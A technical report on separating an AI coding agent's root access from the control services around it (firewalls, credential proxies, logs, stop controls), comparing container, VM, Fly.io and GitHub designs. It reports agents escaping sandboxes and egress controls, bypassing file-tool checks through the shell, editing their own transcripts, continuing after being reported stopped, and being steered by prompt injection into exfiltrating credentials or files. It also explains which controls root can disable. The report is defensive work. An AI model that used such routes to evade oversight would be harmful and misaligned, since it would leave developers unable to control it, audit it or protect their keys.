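# Separating an AI agent's working privileges from administrator rights over its virtual machine

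## What administrator rights mean in a container, a virtual machine and its host

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model writes and runs software. The agent edits files, executes commands, reads the output and decides on the next step. Much of this work needs administrator rights. On Linux the administrator account is called root, and a program that runs as root can normally read every file on the machine, stop every other program and rewrite the network rules. An agent given root to install a database can therefore also remove whatever its owner installed to limit it.

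Those limits come from the control services, which are the programs that hold credentials, enforce network and file rules, keep logs and can stop the agent. A typical one is a credential proxy, which adds the real key or token to an approved request so that the agent never holds it. In Anthropic's guide *Securely deploying AI agents*, the same proxy can also check each request against an egress allowlist (the network destinations that the agent's environment may contact) and log the traffic. The guide's reasons for such precautions are that models make mistakes and that instructions hidden in a file or web page can steer an agent, an attack called prompt injection.

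Separating the agent's root access from the control services is meant to let the agent install, reconfigure and break anything in its own work area without reaching the keys, disrupting the network rules or logs, or preventing a person from stopping it.

### The kernel, user IDs and root

The kernel is the core program of an operating system. It manages memory, disks and network cards, and other programs reach them through system calls, which are requests that the kernel grants or refuses. Every running program, or process, has a user ID, a number that identifies the account it runs under. When an ordinary user's process tries to open a file, the kernel compares the process's user and group IDs with the file's permissions. Root is the account with user ID 0, and its processes "bypass all kernel permission checks", according to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*.

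That traditional rule is still a fair first approximation. Since version 2.2, though, Linux has divided root's authority into separate powers, called capabilities, which an administrator can grant or withhold one at a time. Docker, the company behind the best-known container software, gives the example of a web server that needs a port number below 1024. Linux normally reserves those ports for root, but the server can be given only the capability to use them and otherwise run as an ordinary user. Someone who takes over the server then gains much less power than root has.

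The Linux man-pages describe several dozen capabilities. These six bear most directly on the control services:

| Linux capability | What it permits | What is at stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` | Reading and writing files regardless of their permissions | Stored keys, log files |
| `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` | Reading and altering the memory of other processes | Keys in a running proxy |
| `CAP_KILL` | Sending signals, including the one that ends a process, to any process | Proxies, log writers, monitors |
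| `CAP_NET_ADMIN` | Changing network interfaces, routes and the firewall | The egress allowlist |
| `CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL` | Turning the kernel's audit log on or off and changing its filters | The record of what the agent did |
| `CAP_SYS_MODULE` | Loading code into the kernel | Every rule that the kernel enforces |

Capabilities divide root's powers unevenly. One of them, `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, covers mounting file systems and so many unrelated operations that the manual advises kernel developers to stop adding to it and describes it as "the new root". Withholding a dozen minor capabilities does little to restrict a process that keeps `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. A process with user ID 0 but few capabilities, however, may be unable to do most of what people associate with root.

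### Containers share a kernel

A container is a group of ordinary processes with a limited view of the machine they run on. Most of this isolation comes from namespaces. According to the Linux manual page *namespaces(7)*, a namespace wraps a system-wide resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own copy. Separate types of namespace cover process IDs, the file tree, network devices and ports, hostnames and user IDs. A process in a container can list only the programs running in that container, and it cannot send signals to any others.

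Containers usually rely on two other kernel features as well. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time a container can use. This stops one container from starving the others but, as Docker points out, does not keep a container's data private. System-call filters block calls that the container should not need.

Container root is root as seen from inside the container. It owns the files there, so it can install software and change the configuration, but the program that starts the container normally withholds much of root's authority. Docker drops every capability outside a short default list, and a container can run without the power to mount file systems, load kernel modules or send raw network packets. Container root therefore has, in Docker's words, "much less privileges than the real 'root'". Whether it is also root outside the container depends on the user namespace, a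 setting that can map root inside to an ordinary user outside. Docker leaves this setting off by default. Without it, the kernel still treats container root as user ID 0, and only the restricted view, the filters and the missing capabilities limit what it can do.

A container's weak point is that it shares a kernel with everything outside it, so a flaw in how the kernel handles a system call from inside the container can expose the whole machine. Administrators can block more system calls, but this breaks programs that use them. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a count by other researchers in which a typical Ubuntu 15.04 system needed 224 different system calls to run without problems. Choosing which calls to block is difficult for a coding agent because nobody knows beforehand which compiler, database or test suite it will run.

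### Virtual machines have their own

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, disk and network card. The hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and keeps each one's memory and devices apart from those of the host, the real computer underneath, which may be a user's laptop or a cloud server. (Container manuals often use "host" for whatever machine runs the container, even if that machine is itself virtual. Here the word always means the computer on which the virtual machine runs.)

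A virtual machine has a considerable advantage for an agent that needs root. Agache and colleagues explain that untrusted code in a virtual machine can generally use everything its own kernel offers, because the design already treats that kernel as untrusted. The processor's virtualization hardware and a program much smaller than a general-purpose kernel isolate the virtual machine from the host. An agent with root can therefore load a kernel module or crash the virtual machine while the host's kernel keeps running.

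Each virtual machine needs memory for a whole second kernel, and a typical one used to take seconds to start. MicroVMs are small virtual machines that reduce this overhead by leaving out most of the simulated hardware. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud services, starts application code in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory for each microVM. It also has fewer places for a flaw because it has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, the older program it replaced in that role.

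gVisor takes a different route. It is a user-space program, meaning one that runs outside the kernel like any ordinary application, and it handles most system calls in place of the host kernel. gVisor's developers illustrate this with a process that asks for its own ID number: gVisor looks the number up in its own table and answers, and the host kernel never receives the call. When gVisor does need the host kernel, it makes its own, much narrower set of calls. Root inside such a sandbox, even with extra capabilities, changes only simulated resources such as the sandbox's own clock, according to gVisor's *Security Model*.

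According to Anthropic, gVisor causes almost no slowdown for pure computation, but simple system calls take twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files can take up to 10 to 200 times as long. Installing packages and compiling code both involve a lot of opening and closing files. Programs also fail if they need a kernel feature that gVisor doesn't implement.

A separate kernel is generally stronger protection than a shared one, but it has limits. The gVisor developers warn against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system safer by itself, since the code that simulates devices can have flaws too. A hypervisor also gives no protection on connections that its owner has left open. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) cites the case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents found and used a chain of flaws to get past the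 controls on outside communication and reach the internet.

### Three holders of root on one laptop

Consider a developer's laptop. On it runs a Linux virtual machine, and inside the virtual machine runs a work container, the container in which the agent runs commands and edits files. The virtual machine also runs a firewall and a program that writes logs. The developer has shared one project directory with the work container as a mount, which is a directory from one system made visible inside another. Three different accounts in this arrangement could go by the name of root:

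| Holder | Can read | Can change | Can switch off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Container root | Files and processes in the work container, and the shared project | Packages, settings and services in the container, and the project if the mount is writable | Programs in the container, including any monitor that runs there |
| VM root | Every file in the virtual machine and the memory of every process, including those in the container | The virtual machine's firewall, kernel modules, clock and audit rules | The firewall, the log writer, the work container and the virtual machine itself |
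| Root on the host | The virtual machine's memory and disk, and the laptop's own files | The virtual machine's disk, settings and network connection | The whole virtual machine and any control service on the laptop |

(On a Mac or a Windows laptop, the third holder is that system's own administrator.)

Each layer has authority over the layers inside it. The virtual machine's kernel treats the work container's processes as ordinary processes, so VM root can inspect and stop them. The host has the same kind of authority over the virtual machine. Carlos Bilbao of AMD, in documentation he proposed for the Linux kernel in 2023, wrote that a traditional hypervisor "has unlimited access to guest data", where the guest is the virtual machine. The exception is confidential computing, which protects a virtual machine's memory from its host.

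Stopping a virtual machine from outside is also simple and does not depend on anything running inside it. Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker's microVMs appear in the host's list of processes and that the standard `kill` command works on them. The account that started a process can normally end it, so this does not require root on the host.

Suppose a credential proxy holds the token for the developer's code repository. If the proxy runs in the virtual machine, next to the work container, container root cannot read the token, but VM root can, either from the file that stores it or from the proxy's memory. If the proxy runs on the laptop, VM root cannot read it either. What an agent with root can do therefore depends largely on whether it has root in the container, the virtual machine or the laptop.

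The row for container root also holds only if the container is set up carefully. Docker acknowledges that the default capabilities and mounts may not fully isolate a container, especially when combined with a kernel flaw. An administrator can also add capabilities until container root can do almost as much as VM root.

Many developers run coding agents in neither a container nor a virtual machine. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his own professional and university networks and reasonably treats the figure as anecdotal. Without a sandbox, the agent's commands run under the developer's own account, and any request for root is for root on the developer's laptop.

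### Why agents ask for root

An agent most often needs root to install system packages. A project may need a compiler, a graphics library or a database client, and the Linux package manager writes these into directories that belong to root. The agent may also need root to run services. To test a web application, it may have to start a database server, create an account for it, edit its configuration under `/etc` and open a low-numbered port. Root inside the container is enough for nearly all of this, because the files, accounts and ports belong to the container.

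Building container images is harder. An image is the packaged file system from which a container starts. Many projects ship their software as images, so the agent has to build images and run containers to test its work. In Docker, a background program called the Docker daemon builds the images, and it runs as root unless the administrator chooses rootless mode. Anyone who can control the daemon can make it share any directory on its machine with a new container, without restriction, so Docker advises that only trusted users should control it.

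According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, connecting the work container to the laptop's own Docker daemon would give the agent full access to the developer's environment. Docker's product for coding agents gives each virtual machine its own daemon, and the agent runs as an ordinary user who may use `sudo` to run commands as root. Docker relies on the hypervisor for isolation, not on any division of privileges inside the virtual machine. Prasakis's threat model likewise counts the agent as fully privileged within the sandbox, whether the cause is an injected instruction or the model's own error. Such an agent has VM root in practice, so it can read or stop any control service that shares its virtual machine.

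## Deciding which controls must hold when the agent has root

Before deciding where the control services should run, a developer needs to list what the agent must not read, change or stop, and name the component that enforces each rule. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) similarly divides security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification, and denial of use, which means keeping people from information they are entitled to. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication was that the intruder might be "an otherwise legitimate user". A coding agent fits this description because its owner installed it and gave it the job.

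Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists three sources of harm. A user can misuse the agent, through malice or carelessness. The model can do something harmful that nobody requested (Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task). Outsiders can attack through the tools, files and network connections that the agent uses. The rules are much the same for all three, because a key that never enters the agent's environment cannot leak from it, whatever the cause.

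The owner can't count on the model to refuse, either. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, playing the attacker in an internal exercise, tricked an employee into giving a malicious prompt to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with a request to send out the employee's cloud credentials, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, treat the model as completely untrusted. They compare it to a user who falls for a phishing email, and say the operating system should stay secure even when that happens.

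In a suitable threat model, therefore, the agent may use every power its root account provides and may find a kernel flaw that turns container root into VM root. The developer, the laptop and the remote services start out trustworthy.

### A package, an image, a model API and a repository

On the developer's laptop described earlier, with its Linux virtual machine and work container, the agent has to add a feature to a web application. It installs a database library as a system package, builds a container image of the application, calls one model API (a network service that lets programs use a language model) and pushes the finished code to one repository.

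To install the package, the agent needs root in the work container and a connection to a package server. To build the image, it needs a program that builds images and a connection to the registry that stores the base image. The model API requires a key, and the repository requires a token. Nothing in the job requires the developer's other files or other repositories, or the power to change a firewall. Five rules follow:

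- **Network rule:** the agent may contact the package server, the image registry, the model API and the repository's server. A firewall and a proxy enforce this egress allowlist.
- **Credential:** the agent may use the API key and the repository token but not read them. A credential proxy adds them to approved requests.
- **Log:** the agent's actions leave a record that it cannot edit or switch off. A log writer collects the entries.
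- **Stop control:** the developer can end the agent's work at any time. The component is whichever program can kill the container or the virtual machine.
- **File rule:** the agent may read and write the project directory and none of the developer's other files. The mount settings enforce this, together with the program that shares the directory.

It is easy to name the wrong component as the one that enforces a control. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found that individual tools did the file checks, so when the file tool refused to write to a path, the agent could still write there through the shell. The agents also kept their transcripts in files that their own tools could modify, and a task that an agent reported as stopped could keep running. These results are directly relevant to the file rule,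 the log and the stop control, but they come from non-interactive runs with one model and may change with new product versions.

Pirch and colleagues found something similar in four open-source assistants of the OpenClaw type, which connect to a user's files and accounts and accept third-party extensions. All four enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that handled untrusted input.

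### Why a control fails under the agent's own root

Suppose that root "governs" a process if the kernel lets that root account stop the process, read its memory or replace its files. The argument for separation then has four steps:

1. A rule takes effect through a running process or through settings that the kernel applies.
2. Root can stop or alter any process it governs, and root over the whole machine can also change the kernel's settings.
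3. If the agent's root governs the process or settings behind a rule, the rule holds only while the agent leaves them alone.
4. To hold whatever the agent does, the rule needs an enforcer that the agent's root does not govern.

Adding a second process that restarts the first doesn't solve the problem, because root can stop both. Hiding the configuration or changing its file permissions doesn't help for long either, because root can search the disk and override the permissions.

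Saltzer and Schroeder described the same difficulty in hardware, using the example of a register that marks which part of memory a program may use. If any program could load the register with any value, they wrote, "there would be no protection". The processor therefore accepts a new value only when a special bit marks the running program as the supervisor, and other programs cannot set that bit themselves. The supervisor also keeps its table of permitted values in memory that other programs cannot reach, so they cannot change the settings that protect everyone's data.

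They also showed that checking who has access now is not enough. To find out whether a user, O'Hara, could read a file, you must also ask whether he could change the file's permissions, whether he could change who may change them, and so on. In the running example, this question matters most when the agent builds the image. Even if container root cannot read the repository token, an agent that controls a Docker daemon running as root in the virtual machine can use a routine build step to gain VM root in practice, without any change to the work container's settings.

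OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, is a good example of this separation. Its server needs root to open terminals for users and a private key to prove its identity. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) divided the server into a small monitor that keeps root and a child process without root that handles all the network traffic. An attacker who takes over the child cannot stop the monitor or read its memory, because the child runs under its own user ID. If the child had kept user ID 0, the division would have achieved very little, because root can access every process.

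OpenSSH's new design left about a third of the code running with privilege, and logins took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. It would also have limited the damage from several earlier flaws, including one in an outside compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

The comparison is imperfect because a coding agent often needs root to do its work, unlike the OpenSSH child. A user namespace can meet this need by making the agent root in the container but an ordinary user everywhere else in the virtual machine.

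The main argument against mapping root in the container directly onto root in the VM is that every other restriction on the container then has to be right. If someone mounts one directory too many, the agent may be able to rewrite root's files there, which could include the firewall's configuration. If container root is mapped to an ordinary user instead, the same mistake exposes only what an ordinary user could read or change. Mapping to an ordinary user does not remove kernel flaws, so it lowers the risk from an agent with root in the container but does not protect against one with root in the VM.

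All of this is consistent with least privilege, the principle that every program should have only the privileges its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder used it to decide where to put internal barriers, which they called "firewalls". The agent's job requires root over the packages in its container but not over the network rules, so a barrier belongs between the two.

### What the control services may do for the agent

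An agent that could reach nothing outside its container would be easy to contain, but it could not push code. Lampson (1973) addressed this conflict in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, which examines how to run a program so that it cannot leak its caller's data. Forbidding the program to call any other program would be sufficient, but he considered that rule "quite impractical". He proposed instead that any untrusted program called by a confined program must also be confined. The supervisor, roughly the operating system of the time, could not be confined, so the caller had to trust it.

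Under Lampson's rule, the image builder in the example and every container it starts belong inside the agent's boundary, because the builder runs whatever the agent puts in the build file. The firewall and the credential proxy belong outside, and they can be trusted only if they do not help the agent leak data.

A credential proxy that adds the token to any request would fail that test. Provos and colleagues let the OpenSSH child process request a digital signature but gave it no way to request the private key. The monitor accepts a short list of requests, which changes as the login proceeds, and shuts down if it receives anything else. A proxy for a coding agent can similarly accept a push to one repository and refuse other uses of the token. Keeping the list short will be harder, though, because an agent's work varies far more than a login does.

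Even approved connections can carry data out. Lampson's example was the bill that a service sends to its owner, which could contain hidden information about the customer. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, had a similar problem. Its egress allowlist included Anthropic's own API, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's files through that API to someone else's account. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the allowlist.

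Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that address. By that standard, the example's network rule, "may contact the repository's server", is too broad, and the developer should narrow it to the one repository.

Lampson also described covert channels, in which one program signals to another by, for example, varying how heavily it loads the machine. Blocking them can take substantial resources, and he suggested that some customers might settle for limiting how much data could leak. The threat model for a developer's laptop can reasonably leave out covert channels, since an agent allowed to push code already has a much faster way to send data.

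### Which controls survive which kind of root

The table below applies the argument to the five rules. The last column covers the case where someone else has taken over the laptop's administrator account.

| Control | Against container root | Against VM root | Against a compromised host |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network rule | Holds if the container cannot change the virtual machine's firewall or find a route around it | Holds only if the firewall or proxy runs outside the virtual machine | Fails on the laptop, though a separate company firewall may still block traffic |
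| Credential | Holds if the proxy keeps the key and token outside the container | Holds only if the proxy runs outside the virtual machine | Fails, though the developer can revoke the key and token |
| Log | Holds if the container can send entries but not edit them | Entries already stored outside the virtual machine survive, but new ones from inside may be false | Only copies on another machine survive |
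| Stop control | Holds if the program that ends the container runs outside it | Holds if the developer stops the virtual machine from the laptop | Fails, though revoking the key and token still cuts off the access they gave |
| File rule | Holds if the container's mounts expose only the project | Covers only what the laptop enforces, since VM root can reach every directory shared with the virtual machine | Fails |

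The log can remain partly useful after the agent gets root on the virtual machine (VM). Saltzer and Schroeder discussed recording a break-in reliably instead of preventing it, and noted that a clever attacker can undo records of tampering stored inside the system. A log writer in the VM has this weakness once the agent has root there. If the log writer sends each entry to the laptop immediately, the developer keeps a reliable record up to the takeover. After that, a proxy on the laptop can still record the agent's network requests, but not the commands it runs.

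The file rule is easy to misjudge because both the laptop and the virtual machine apply it. Suppose the laptop shares the developer's whole home directory with the virtual machine, which shares only the project with the work container. An agent with root in the container can read only the project, but if it has root on the virtual machine, it can read the whole home directory, including any keys stored there. The developer should therefore share only the project with the virtual machine.

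No control on the laptop holds once the laptop is compromised. The only controls left are those that other machines or organizations enforce, which is a good reason to use credentials with narrow powers. Anthropic gives each Cowork virtual machine a token with limited powers for one session, and can revoke it without cancelling the user's own access.

### Root in the container or over the whole virtual machine

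Designers disagree about how much root access to give the agent. In *IACT*, Lu (2025) limits root access to a container, a policy Lu calls "Root Inside, Zero Trust Outside". Agents on kragent.ai, the service Lu describes, have root "relative to the container", so they can install packages and configure their environment. The container has no access to the host or the internal network, and the program that manages the agents runs separately in a trusted environment.

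This arrangement gives the agent most of what it needs and lets control services run on the same machine with little overhead. It assumes that the agent cannot exploit the shared kernel, that no mount or capability gives it too much access, and that no program with greater privileges runs commands for it. The image build is most likely to break the last assumption.

Keeping API keys out of the text a model reads is easy to mistake for keeping them from the agent. The service Lu describes puts the keys in the environment variables of the process that runs a tool, which prevents the model from repeating them in its output. But root can read the environment variables of any process it governs, so the keys are safe from the agent only if the tool runs outside the agent's container. Lu presents the paper as an experience report, and its two case studies (setting up an image generator and transcribing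 physics lectures) do not test the boundary against an attack.

Docker, by contrast, gives the agent the whole virtual machine and relies on the hypervisor. The developer doesn't have to work out which of root's powers are dangerous, and building images needs no special treatment. A flaw in the virtual machine's kernel gives the agent little it doesn't already have.

Docker's position depends on the hypervisor containing the agent and on every important control running outside the virtual machine, as Docker's own network and credential proxies do. It also depends on root in the virtual machine being unable to do harm through anything the laptop shares with it. A project directory that the agent can write to is an obvious problem, since Docker acknowledges that no boundary then separates the agent's edits from the developer's files.

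Docker's assumptions are easier to defend for an agent that builds images and runs unfamiliar code, but they require a host where the developer can run control services. Someone who rents a virtual machine from a cloud provider usually can't run services on its host, and must either put the controls on another machine or keep them in the agent's virtual machine and rely on something like Lu's container.

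A developer with a laptop can combine the two by giving the agent root in a container whose root is an ordinary user elsewhere in the virtual machine, and running the most important controls on the laptop. Anthropic accepts a similar mixture in Cowork, where two of the six main isolation mechanisms would still hold if the agent had root in the virtual machine. In the running example, the credential proxy should move to the laptop first, because a stolen token works from anywhere until someone revokes it, whereas a developer can repair a firewall after it fails.

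### Why permission prompts cannot replace the boundary

Many coding agents ask for the user's approval before running a command. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely and required approval for writing files, running shell commands and using the network. According to Anthropic's usage data, users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

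Users approved about thirteen of every fourteen requests, so if a harmful request arrived, they would have little reason to expect that it differed from the others. Most of an agent's requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not show that users approved the wrong things. Experienced users approved automatically about twice as often as new ones. They also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, but that helps only if they notice a problem in time.

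A careful user also can't see everything a command will do, because the approval prompt describes only the command itself. If the developer lets the agent install the database library, the package's installation scripts run as root. If the developer approves the image build, the builder runs every instruction in the build file. Both the scripts and the build may start other programs without the agent asking again. In the exercise with the cloud credentials, the employee had supplied the harmful instructions, so asking what the user wanted would not have helped.

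Software can take over some of the approvals. Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to judge commands, and Anthropic reports that it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that overstep the agent's task. Anthropic therefore describes it as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. Li and colleagues point out that an agent can also influence the judgment of such monitors, because they read text that it controls.

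A boundary makes prompts more useful by making them rarer. When Anthropic added a sandbox that allowed writing in the project directory and denied network access by default, the number of permission prompts fell by 84%. With the five controls in place, the agent in the example could reinstall its package and rebuild its image without asking for permission. The developer would see a prompt when the agent tried to contact a fifth network destination, and a control service outside the agent's reach would enforce the developer's answer.

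## Placing the control services beside the agent in the same virtual machine

A developer who has no access to the host would naturally put the control services in the agent's own virtual machine. The agent runs in a work container, and the firewall, credential proxy and log writer run beside it, either directly on the machine's operating system or in their own containers. This setup is convenient and adds little overhead, since the agent and the control services exchange requests without leaving the machine, and deleting the machine removes them all.

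The layout needs a container, because separate user accounts alone may not keep the agent away from the control services. In Cloudflare's sandboxes for untrusted code, for example, every process has the same Linux capabilities as root, and Cloudflare warns that running a command as a separate Linux user does not prevent it from accessing files. An agent there could read a credential proxy's files even if the proxy had its own account.

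Fly.io, GitHub and NVIDIA each use a version of this layout. Only Fly.io gives the agent root in its container, but it does not offer that container as a security boundary. GitHub and NVIDIA rely on the separation for security, and both keep the system's files read-only for the agent. A developer who wants to give the agent root and still protect the control services can't use any of the three designs unchanged.

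### An inner container on Fly.io Sprites

Fly.io, a cloud hosting company, launched Sprites in January 2026. A Sprite is a small Linux virtual machine that starts in a second or two, keeps its files between sessions and goes to sleep when idle. The user has root access, and Fly.io preinstalls several coding agents.

As Fly.io explains in *The Design & Implementation of Sprites*, the user's code runs in an inner container. Fly.io's own programs run outside any container, in the virtual machine's root namespace. ("Root" here means the top level, not the administrator account.) They include the storage system, logging and a service manager that restarts the user's programs when the Sprite wakes.

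Fly.io uses this arrangement for operational reasons. It can restart the user's environment without rebooting the virtual machine, even when it restores an earlier copy of the disk. Its developers can also change the management programs in new Sprites without touching the software on the physical servers, where a mistake could affect every customer. Fly.io does not claim that the inner container protects the management programs from the user. *Run Any Code Fearlessly*, its guide to running untrusted code, argues that a container on a shared kernel is not good enough and that such code needs its own kernel. Each Sprite has its own kernel, but the user's code and Fly.io's management programs share it.

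When a developer runs `sprite exec` on a laptop to install a database library, the `sprite` program sends the command and the developer's token to Fly.io's API. The request usually goes directly to the developer's virtual machine, which wakes if it was asleep. The management programs start the command in the inner container, where it installs the library as container root, and the output returns to the laptop.

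By default, the Sprite's network requests are unrestricted. The developer can set an egress allowlist from outside the Sprite. The list works through the domain name system, which translates names into network addresses. According to Fly.io's *Networking* page, a program that looks up an allowed name gets an address and can connect to it, while a lookup of any other name fails at once. The Sprite also blocks connections to any address that did not come from an allowed lookup, so a program cannot get around the list by connecting to an address directly.

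Fly.io states that code in the Sprite cannot change this policy even if it has root. The claim covers container root, the only root a Sprite's user has. Whether an agent with VM root could change the policy depends on where the filter runs, which Fly.io does not specify. Its API reference lists *Network Policy* under `sprite-env`, which is also the name of a tool inside each Sprite. A user who asked *Can Sprites reach internal Fly services (6PN / .internal)?* found the inner container at 10.0.0.1 and its name server at 10.0.0.2. Both details suggest that the filter runs inside the virtual machine but don't prove it, so it is safer to assume that an agent with VM root could switch it off.

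Root in the inner container is also weaker than full root. In a Fly.io forum post, *docker exec doesn't work for most images within a sprite*, Cliff reported that it had 16 of Linux's 41 capabilities, based on tests he ran with coding agents. These include overriding file permissions, stopping processes and configuring the network, but not reading other processes' memory, controlling the audit log or loading kernel modules.

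They also include `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, which the Linux manual compares to root. This matters less if the inner container's root is an ordinary user elsewhere in the virtual machine, but Cliff's results do not show whether it is.

The missing capabilities prevent some work. Cliff could start Docker containers inside his Sprite, but he could not run further commands in containers for common databases such as Postgres and Redis, and debugging tools failed. Asking Docker for a "privileged" container, which normally has every capability, did not help because the kernel does not let a container exceed the capability limit of the environment it runs in.

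The same limit helps the defender considerably. The agent can build images with its own Docker daemon, and the daemon and its containers have no more capabilities than the agent already had.

The agent can also make requests to the management programs. According to *Sprites Documentation (Full Content)* (2026), programs inside a Sprite can register services, save copies of the disk and keep the Sprite awake for up to an hour at a time, with no limit on renewals. The software developer Simon Willison lists a command that restores an earlier copy of the disk and restarts the environment.

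Ending the agent's session does not stop a service the agent has registered, and the service manager restarts that service when the Sprite wakes. A developer who wants to be certain the agent has stopped should destroy the Sprite.

Fly.io does keep one important control service outside the virtual machine. Its Connectors store the token for a service such as GitHub or Slack in the organization's account. The Sprite sends a request without a token to Fly.io's gateway, which identifies the Sprite, checks whether it may use the requested function and adds the token. An agent with VM root could still use the connector but could not read the token. The developer's token for Fly.io's own API must also stay out of the Sprite, because anyone who holds it can rewrite the network policy.

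### A container for each control service on GitHub

GitHub Agentic Workflows let an agent work on a code repository without supervision, for example to correct documentation or write tests. They run on GitHub Actions, an automation service that runs each job on a temporary virtual machine called a runner. GitHub's documentation often calls the runner "the host", but this report calls it the virtual machine.

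Programs in an ordinary Actions job can all read the same secrets from environment variables and configuration files. In GitHub's *Under the hood*, published in March 2026, the company assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't and will abuse the connections it has. It therefore puts the agent in one container and the control services in three others:

| Container | What it does | What it holds |
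| --- | --- | --- |
| Firewall | Checks each outgoing connection against the egress allowlist | The allowlist and a log of destinations |
| API proxy | Passes the agent's requests to the model | The token for the model |
| Tool gateway | Starts the programs that provide the agent's tools and passes requests to them | The tools' credentials |

GitHub calls the last of these the MCP gateway, after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

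Before the agent starts, the workflow installs compilers and other software on the runner, which the agent might then use to run the project's tests. GitHub's *Security Architecture* for the firewall explains that, in the mode that lets the agent use the runner's software, the agent's commands run as an ordinary user without the capability to change the network settings. System directories are read-only. The agent can therefore run the tests but cannot install system packages, so the workflow's author has to install any that the tests need in an earlier step.

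If the tests contact a website over an encrypted connection, the request takes this path:

1. Rules in the agent's container redirect the connection to the firewall's proxy, whatever proxy settings the program uses.
2. The proxy reads the destination's domain name, which is visible without decrypting the traffic, and compares it with a list of blocked domains and then with the allowlist.
3. If the allowlist includes the domain, the proxy opens the connection and passes the encrypted data through. Otherwise it returns an error.
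4. A second set of rules, on the runner itself, drops traffic that tries to leave without going through the proxy, apart from name lookups to approved servers.

The runner's rules back up the rules in the container. If the redirection fails to load, the agent's traffic goes straight to the runner's rules, which drop it. If the proxy crashes, connections time out.

The exception is an attacker with root on the runner, who could delete the runner's firewall rules and open the network. GitHub accepts this risk because such an attacker could already read the runner's secrets and change its code, and because every job starts with a new runner and new rules. This is reasonable for the firewall, since the attacker would already have everything the rules protect. Accepting the risk also means that GitHub's protections on the runner depend on the agent never getting root on the VM.

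Requests to the model go through the API proxy, which adds the token. GitHub's *Security Architecture* for Agentic Workflows warns that the proxy does not authenticate individual programs in the agent's container. A script the agent downloads can therefore use the model at the owner's expense, although it can't read the token.

To read an issue (a discussion thread attached to the repository), the agent contacts the tool gateway through the firewall. The gateway passes the request to a separate container that holds the GitHub token and offers only reading functions.

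### The gateway's access to Docker

The gateway starts these tool containers through the Docker socket, which programs use to send instructions to the Docker daemon. Anyone who can use the socket can request a privileged container, which can take control of the virtual machine's kernel, as Docker's *Key features and benefits* warns. The gateway is therefore as powerful as root on the VM, even if it runs under a non-root user ID and its own container has few capabilities.

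GitHub hides the socket from the agent and acknowledges that it must trust the gateway. But the agent sends requests to the gateway throughout the job. If a malformed request let the agent take over the gateway, the agent would control the Docker daemon and, through it, the firewall and the API proxy. Like the privileged monitor in OpenSSH, the gateway has to read messages from an untrusted program, so it is safe only if its code is simple and it accepts only a few kinds of request.

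The firewall is better protected, because GitHub's setup process gives up the power to change the network rules before starting the agent. A gateway could do something similar by starting every tool container in advance and then closing its connection to the socket. The agent could then no longer ask for a new tool halfway through a job, but few jobs should need one.

Hiding the socket also prevents the agent from building images with the runner's Docker daemon. In the web application example, the workflow would have to build the image in a later job, after the agent had finished the code. The agent would have to run again after each failed build, which is slow. A Sprite avoids this delay because its user can run a Docker daemon in the inner container.

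### Sharing the runner's files with the agent

The workflow installed its compilers and interpreters on the runner, outside the agent's container. GitHub could have installed them again inside the container, but this would have duplicated the setup and required more destinations on the firewall's allowlist. GitHub also found that many coding agents rely on full access to the machine and break in a simple container.

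Its solution in *Under the hood* is to mount the runner's entire file system as read-only in the agent's container and cover selected paths with empty temporary directories to hide their contents. It then starts the agent with `chroot`, a Linux operation that makes one directory appear to a process as the top of the file tree. The agent finds all the tools in their usual places but cannot alter them. Its network traffic still goes through the firewall, because `chroot` changes only the view of the files.

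A read-only mount stops the agent from changing files but not from reading them, so a secret on the runner's disk is safe only if someone remembered to hide its path. If a setup step saves a token in an unexpected place, the agent can read it. Listing the directories to share is safer than listing the ones to hide, because forgetting a directory would then, at worst, stop a program from running.

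GitHub's architecture documentation describes a version closer to this, in which the agent can read only some system directories, but can also read and write the home directory, where many programs keep credentials. GitHub's firewall documentation warns about this and suggests that anyone with sensitive secrets there consider the default mode, which does not use the runner's file tree.

I would accept GitHub's compromise on a new runner, which contains little besides public software and the repository. The compromise would be a poor choice for a virtual machine that a developer has used for months, because nobody could list every place where a password or key might be stored.

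### Writes that wait until the agent has finished

An agent without credentials can still cause trouble through actions that its owner permits, such as flooding a repository with pointless issues. GitHub therefore does not let the agent change the repository directly. To post a comment or open a pull request (a proposed code change for others to review), the agent sends a proposal to a tool that stores it. GitHub calls this system Safe Outputs.

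After the agent exits, a series of filters checks the stored proposals. The workflow's author decides which kinds of change to allow and how many, such as at most three pull requests. The filters also remove secrets and unwanted web addresses. A separate job then runs a second AI agent that looks for leaked credentials and malicious code. If it finds any, the workflow stops. Otherwise, further jobs, each with permission for particular kinds of change, apply the proposals to the repository.

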